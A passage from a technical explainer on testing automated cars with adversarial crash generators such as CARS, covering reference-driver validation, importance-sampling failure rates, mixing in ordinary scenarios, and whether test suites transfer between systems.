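CARS, a system Xiao and colleagues published in May 2026, generates crashes and then applies the replay test, with the fuzzy model as its main reference driver. At each step, a classifier ranks the surrounding vehicles by threat, using 13 features such as distance and closing speed. A vehicle becomes the adversary once it has ranked first for five consecutive steps, or half a second. A diffusion model then proposes two seconds of accelerations and turning rates for it.

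For each step of the plan, the diffusion model combines eight bell curves, each with a weight π and a centre μ. During initial training on recorded traffic, it minimises

L = L_fit − λ₁ · H + λ₂ · L_repel

L_fit measures how badly the model predicts recorded movements, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the other terms. The *mixture entropy* H adds up −Σ πₖ log πₖ over the steps of the plan. At each step, it is zero if one curve has all the weight and log 8, or about 2.08, if all eight have equal weights. The *repulsion term* L_repel averages

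exp(−‖μₖ − μₗ‖² / s²)

over all steps and pairs of curves, where s sets the distance scale. Two curves with the same centre contribute 1, and two whose centres are 2s apart contribute only 0.02. The entropy term therefore keeps all eight curves in use, and the repulsion term keeps them from duplicating one another.

Reinforcement learning then trains the model to cause collisions. The published objective for this stage contains neither term, so it does not directly prevent the crashes from becoming more alike.

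The published reward doesn't include the reference driver either, although Xiao and colleagues describe the objective as attribution-aware. The adversary earns points for closing in on the tested car and hitting it, and loses points for taking too long. A gradual approach probably gives the reference driver time to brake, which would explain why so many of the crashes are attributable.

The main experiment used city traffic from the nuScenes dataset and a diffusion-based research planner as the tested system. To measure the variety of severity, Xiao and colleagues sorted the attributable crashes into easy, medium and hard classes by how much braking they demanded of the reference driver. They then calculated the entropy over the classes, scaled from 0 to 1. Infeasible motion is the average share of time steps in which the adversary exceeds a limit on acceleration, jerk or sideways acceleration:

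| Method | Attributable share of crashes | Attributable crashes | Severity entropy | Infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 362 | 0.798 | 0.04% |
| CARS with one bell curve | 45.2% | 28 | 0.797 | 27.40% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 13 | 0.628 | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT (rule-based) | 21.1% | 121 | 0.260 | 73.08% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 30 | 0.528 | 36.39% |

CARS caused 408 collisions and STRIVE about 411, so the two are nearly equal by collision count alone. SafeSim's share comes from only 29 collisions, so its 95 percent interval is wide, at roughly 28 to 62 percent, but still far below the result for CARS.

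The two CARS versions happen to have nearly identical entropies, although they produced different mixes of crashes. In the full version, 7 percent of the attributable crashes were hard and 36 percent were easy. In the version with one bell curve, these shares were reversed. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the classes, so swapping two shares doesn't change it.

When Xiao and colleagues kept only the attributable crashes without any infeasible motion, 352 of 362 remained for the full version but only 7 of 28 for the one-curve version, whose entropy fell to 0.373. The extra curves clearly helped, but the experiment does not isolate the effects of the entropy and repulsion terms, because neither term has any effect when there is only one curve. Comparing eight-curve models with and without each term would show what each contributes.

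The share of crashes attributable to the system also depends on the reference driver. It was 79.7 percent with the regulation's first model and 97.1 percent with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. 73.8 percent of the crashes were avoided by all three reference drivers, and 97.8 percent by at least one.

Xiao and colleagues also ran the generator, without retraining it, on recordings from Chinese motorways and a German roundabout. The attributable share fell to 76.4 percent on the motorways and 57.5 percent at the roundabout. The reference driver cannot steer, so it has fewer ways to avoid a vehicle coming from the side, and some of the roundabout crashes not attributed to the tested system may still be its fault. CARS controls only one adversary at a time, always a vehicle, so it can't produce the failures at the street crossing, which all involve pedestrians.

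### Is the reference driver realistic?

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) compared both of the regulation's models with real drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from American recordings in which another vehicle had cut in, and replaced the human driver's braking with each model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a collision.

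The first model crashed in three events that the human drivers had survived. It braked later than they did in 27 of the 34 events in which it reacted. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the humans in 28 of the 38 events, including five where it braked more than two seconds earlier. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is not competent enough and that the second seems too careful.

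The sample favours the human drivers because a near-crash is a collision that somebody avoided. It also leaves out drivers who were distracted or who steered away. The three crashes therefore show that the first model can fail where people succeed, but they do not show that people are safer overall.

For CARS, the fuzzy model's early braking is the larger concern. A driver model that reacts to every slight drift in the next lane will avoid some crashes that a competent human would not, and the replay test will attribute those crashes to the tested system. Xiao and colleagues call 88.7 percent a lower bound on the share of preventable crashes, but their proof concerns crashes that *some* controller could have prevented. The share that a competent human could have prevented may be lower.

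The replay may also raise the figure, because the program subtracts the reference driver's braking from the speed the tested car originally had. If the tested car was already braking at 3 metres per second squared and the reference driver brakes at 6, the replayed car slows at 9, which exceeds the fuzzy model's own limit.

Regulators are not settling on a single reference driver. Global rules reported by UN News (2026) in June require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed guidance text would have manufacturers explain how they determine that level and would not presume any approach to be better than another. Until a better-validated model exists, the most informative result is the attributable share under each of several reference drivers, along with the crashes whose attribution depends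 on which one is used.

### Turning failures into a failure rate

A set of attributable crashes does not show how often the car would crash, because the generator produces them far more often than they occur in traffic. Importance sampling corrects for this. It works because multiplying and dividing by the generator's probability q(x) leaves the failure probability μ unchanged:

μ = Σ p(x) · 1[x fails] = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · 1[x fails]

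The second sum is an average over scenarios drawn from the generator. Testers can therefore run n generated scenarios, give each a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and calculate

estimate = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · 1[xᵢ fails]

A scenario that accounts for one in a million ordinary drives but one in a hundred generated ones has a weight of 0.0001. The estimate equals μ on average, as long as the generator gives some probability to every failing scenario that can occur.

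A collapsed generator breaks that condition. Suppose a car has two failure modes, A with a probability of 4 in 100,000 and B with a probability of 1 in 100,000. One generator produces both in their true proportions, and another has collapsed onto B. In both cases half of the runs are harmless, and each generator has 1,000 runs:

| Generator | Runs with A | Runs with B | Typical estimate per 100,000 | Standard error |
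|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both modes | 40% | 10% | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| Collapsed onto B | 0% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.03 |

The collapsed generator's estimate is a fifth of the true rate. Its apparent relative error is 3 percent, the same as the correct estimate's, because the calculation measures only how much the sampled weights vary. With 100,000 runs, the apparent error would shrink to 0.3 percent, but the estimate would still be 1.0.

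A common check is whether the weights of all runs, including harmless ones, average 1. Here the missing mode lowers the expected average to 0.99996, a difference too small to detect in so few runs.

Giving A a tiny probability satisfies the condition and makes the estimate correct on average, but almost every individual study would still be badly wrong. If the generator produces A once in a million runs, each occurrence has a weight of 40. With 1,000 runs per study, about 999 in 1,000 studies would miss A and report a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The remaining study would report about 4 percent, 800 times the true rate.

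### Mixing in ordinary scenarios

Testers can prevent extreme weights by drawing a fraction ε of the scenarios from the nominal distribution and the rest from the generator. The combined distribution is

q_mix(x) = ε · p(x) + (1 − ε) · q(x)

and the weight becomes

w(x) = p(x) / [ε · p(x) + (1 − ε) · q(x)] ≤ 1/ε

The limit holds because the generator's part of the denominator cannot be negative. With ε = 0.1, no scenario can have a weight above 10, however rarely the generator produces it.

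This also limits how many extra runs a bad generator can require. The variance of a single weighted result is at most μ/ε − μ², compared with μ − μ² for plain random simulation. With ε = 0.1, testers need at most about ten times as many runs as they would without a generator. A good generator can reduce the number of runs by orders of magnitude, so the risk of needing more is usually acceptable.

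In the example above, however, mode A would appear in the ordinary scenarios only about once in 250,000 runs. A team with 1,000 runs would almost certainly still miss it. With a million runs, A would appear about four times, each time with a weight of 10. The estimate for A would then be 4 in 100,000, with a standard error of 2 in 100,000.

The number of ordinary runs also limits what testers can conclude about unknown failures. If 1,000 runs include 100 ordinary ones and none reveals a new kind of failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the unseen kinds have a combined probability below about 3 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 3 million runs with the same share of ordinary runs. The generator helps testers measure the failures it can produce more quickly, but ruling out others is as slow as with random simulation.

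Testers should choose between the nominal distribution and the generator once per run. If they choose again at every time step, the limit of 1/ε applies to the weight of each step, and these weights multiply. With ε = 0.1, the weight of a 20-step scenario could reach 10²⁰.

### Accelerated testing of a complete driving program

Driving simulations have many steps and many vehicles, which makes importance weights hard to control. To address this, Feng and colleagues (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023) removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the safety-critical ones together. Using the trained traffic with importance weights, they estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulation.

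Liu, Wang and colleagues, including Feng, have since built this kind of testing into a complete safety assessment in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026). They start with simulated traffic in which drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjust the rates of such errors until the simulated crashes resemble recorded ones.

At each moment, the program calculates the *criticality* of every manoeuvre that each surrounding driver could make. This is the manoeuvre's ordinary probability multiplied by the probability that it would cause a crash if a human-like driver were in the tested car. For example, a cut-in with a probability of 0.001 that would cause a crash one time in five has a criticality of 0.0002. The program makes critical manoeuvres more common for the vehicle with the highest total criticality, while the other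 vehicles drive normally.

If the program raises the probability of a cut-in from 0.001 to 0.5, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. Behaviour that the program leaves unchanged has a factor of 1, so altering only one vehicle, and only at critical moments, keeps the weights from varying too widely.

The human-like stand-in can mispredict when an automated car will fail, because the car may fail where people would not. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the adversary's behaviour as a weighted average of ordinary and critical manoeuvres, although their printed formula includes only the critical part. A correct crash rate requires the ordinary part, because without it the adversary would never make a manoeuvre that the stand-in predicts is harmless.

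Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, on a simulated copy of a test site in Michigan. In about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. The simulated human traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. These two rates are close partly because the method adjusts human errors to fit crash data.

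The test also revealed faults that nobody had specified in advance. When another vehicle slightly encroached at a small roundabout, the program sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it.

The result is good evidence that this program was far less safe than human drivers in the simulation, but not a demanding test of accelerated sampling, because at 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, ordinary simulation would produce a crash about every 330 miles. A program as safe as a human driver would be a harder test.

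The researchers also gave the program the true positions of other road users instead of simulated camera images. At the street crossing, this would eliminate the low-sun failures, which account for three in ten failures. No choice of weights could bring them back, because the simulator excludes them, not the generator.

### The right balance for each use

A test suite that works well for one purpose can be misleading for another:

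| Use | Failures that count | Fidelity needed | Diversity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Those attributable to the system | Plausible behaviour | As many different causes as possible |
| Training | Solvable scenarios that the system still finds hard | Plausible behaviour, with ordinary driving mixed in | Enough to prevent over-fitting |
| Comparing systems | All failures in tests that favour no system | The same conditions for every system | The weaknesses of every system |
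| Estimating risk | All failures, including unavoidable ones | Correct frequencies after weighting | Every mode that adds noticeably to the total |

For *debugging*, how often each failure occurs matters mainly for deciding what to repair first. A team that already knows about the van failures learns more from one low-sun crash than from another thousand van crashes, so an archive with one example of each kind of failure may be more useful than a faithful sample.

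Unavoidable crashes are harmful in training because the car receives the same large penalty whatever it does. It cannot learn which action was better, and it may become excessively cautious. *From Attacks to Curricula* uses a rule-based expert driver to teach a generator to prefer dangerous scenarios where a crash can be avoided. A second model predicts how likely the current version of the car is to succeed in each scenario, so that training can focus on its current weaknesses. The complete method needed up to 40.6 percent fewer training steps than a baseline. However, the expert's skill affects which scenarios the generator learns to treat as solvable, and a better driver might cope with ones that the generator avoids.

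Testers should keep the unattributable crashes when *estimating risk*. Passengers are hurt in those too, and human crash rates include accidents that the driver could not have avoided. If a team removed such crashes from the automated car's total but not from the human total, the car would look safer than it is.

Liu and colleagues offer a separate competence test, with fixed situations, for comparing systems. They divide the cases by how hard a car must brake, leave out those that are trivial or where a crash is unavoidable, and test the difficult ones more densely. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 situations. In one that it failed, a pedestrian crossed the road outside a crosswalk, and the car hit them in 79 percent of runs.

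This test's stated confidence of 95 percent depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The roundabout fault gives reason to doubt this assumption, because the program got stuck only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. Even a finely spaced set of cases could have missed the fault.

Small physical tests are even weaker evidence. A Tesla passed all ten cases the team tried on a real track, five in each of two situations. If each set of five were a random sample of cases from its situation, a car that fails 45 percent of all cases in that situation would pass all five about one time in 20.

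### Do test suites transfer between systems?

A test suite built from one system's failures is biased against that system. Suppose two cars each fail in 10 of 1,000 equally likely scenarios, with no failures in common. If a generator finds the first car's ten failures and these become the test suite, the first car fails every test and the second passes them all, although the cars are equally safe.

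Importance weights can't correct this if the generator never produces the second car's failures. Those failures are then a missing mode, and the second car's estimated failure rate is zero. It is fairer to give each car its own generator with the same number of simulations, then run both cars on the combined scenarios. In this example, each car would fail half of them.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the CARS generator transfers to other planners. When they replaced the tested planner without retraining the adversary, the attributable share of crashes stayed at 87.8 percent with one replacement and 86.0 percent with another. Because the adversary reacted to the new planner during each run, these results don't show whether a fixed suite of scenarios would transfer.

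The attributable share also doesn't measure the number of collisions. The published figures imply about 408 collisions with the original planner, 180 with the first replacement and 315 with the second. If each planner was tested in the same number of runs, the adversary caused 56 percent fewer collisions with the first replacement and 23 percent fewer with the second, neither of which it had trained against.

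Narrow suites probably transfer worst, as the near-identical prompts did in the language-model tests by Lee and colleagues. When a more capable system passes most of a suite, as two did with ScenePilot's left turns, the pass rate alone cannot show whether the system is safer or has weaknesses that the suite does not test.

The same applies when developers update a system. Rerunning the old failures is a good way to check that repairs work and that old faults have not returned. But the update may have introduced failures that the old generator did not target, so engineers need to search the new version for failures before they can estimate its failure rate.
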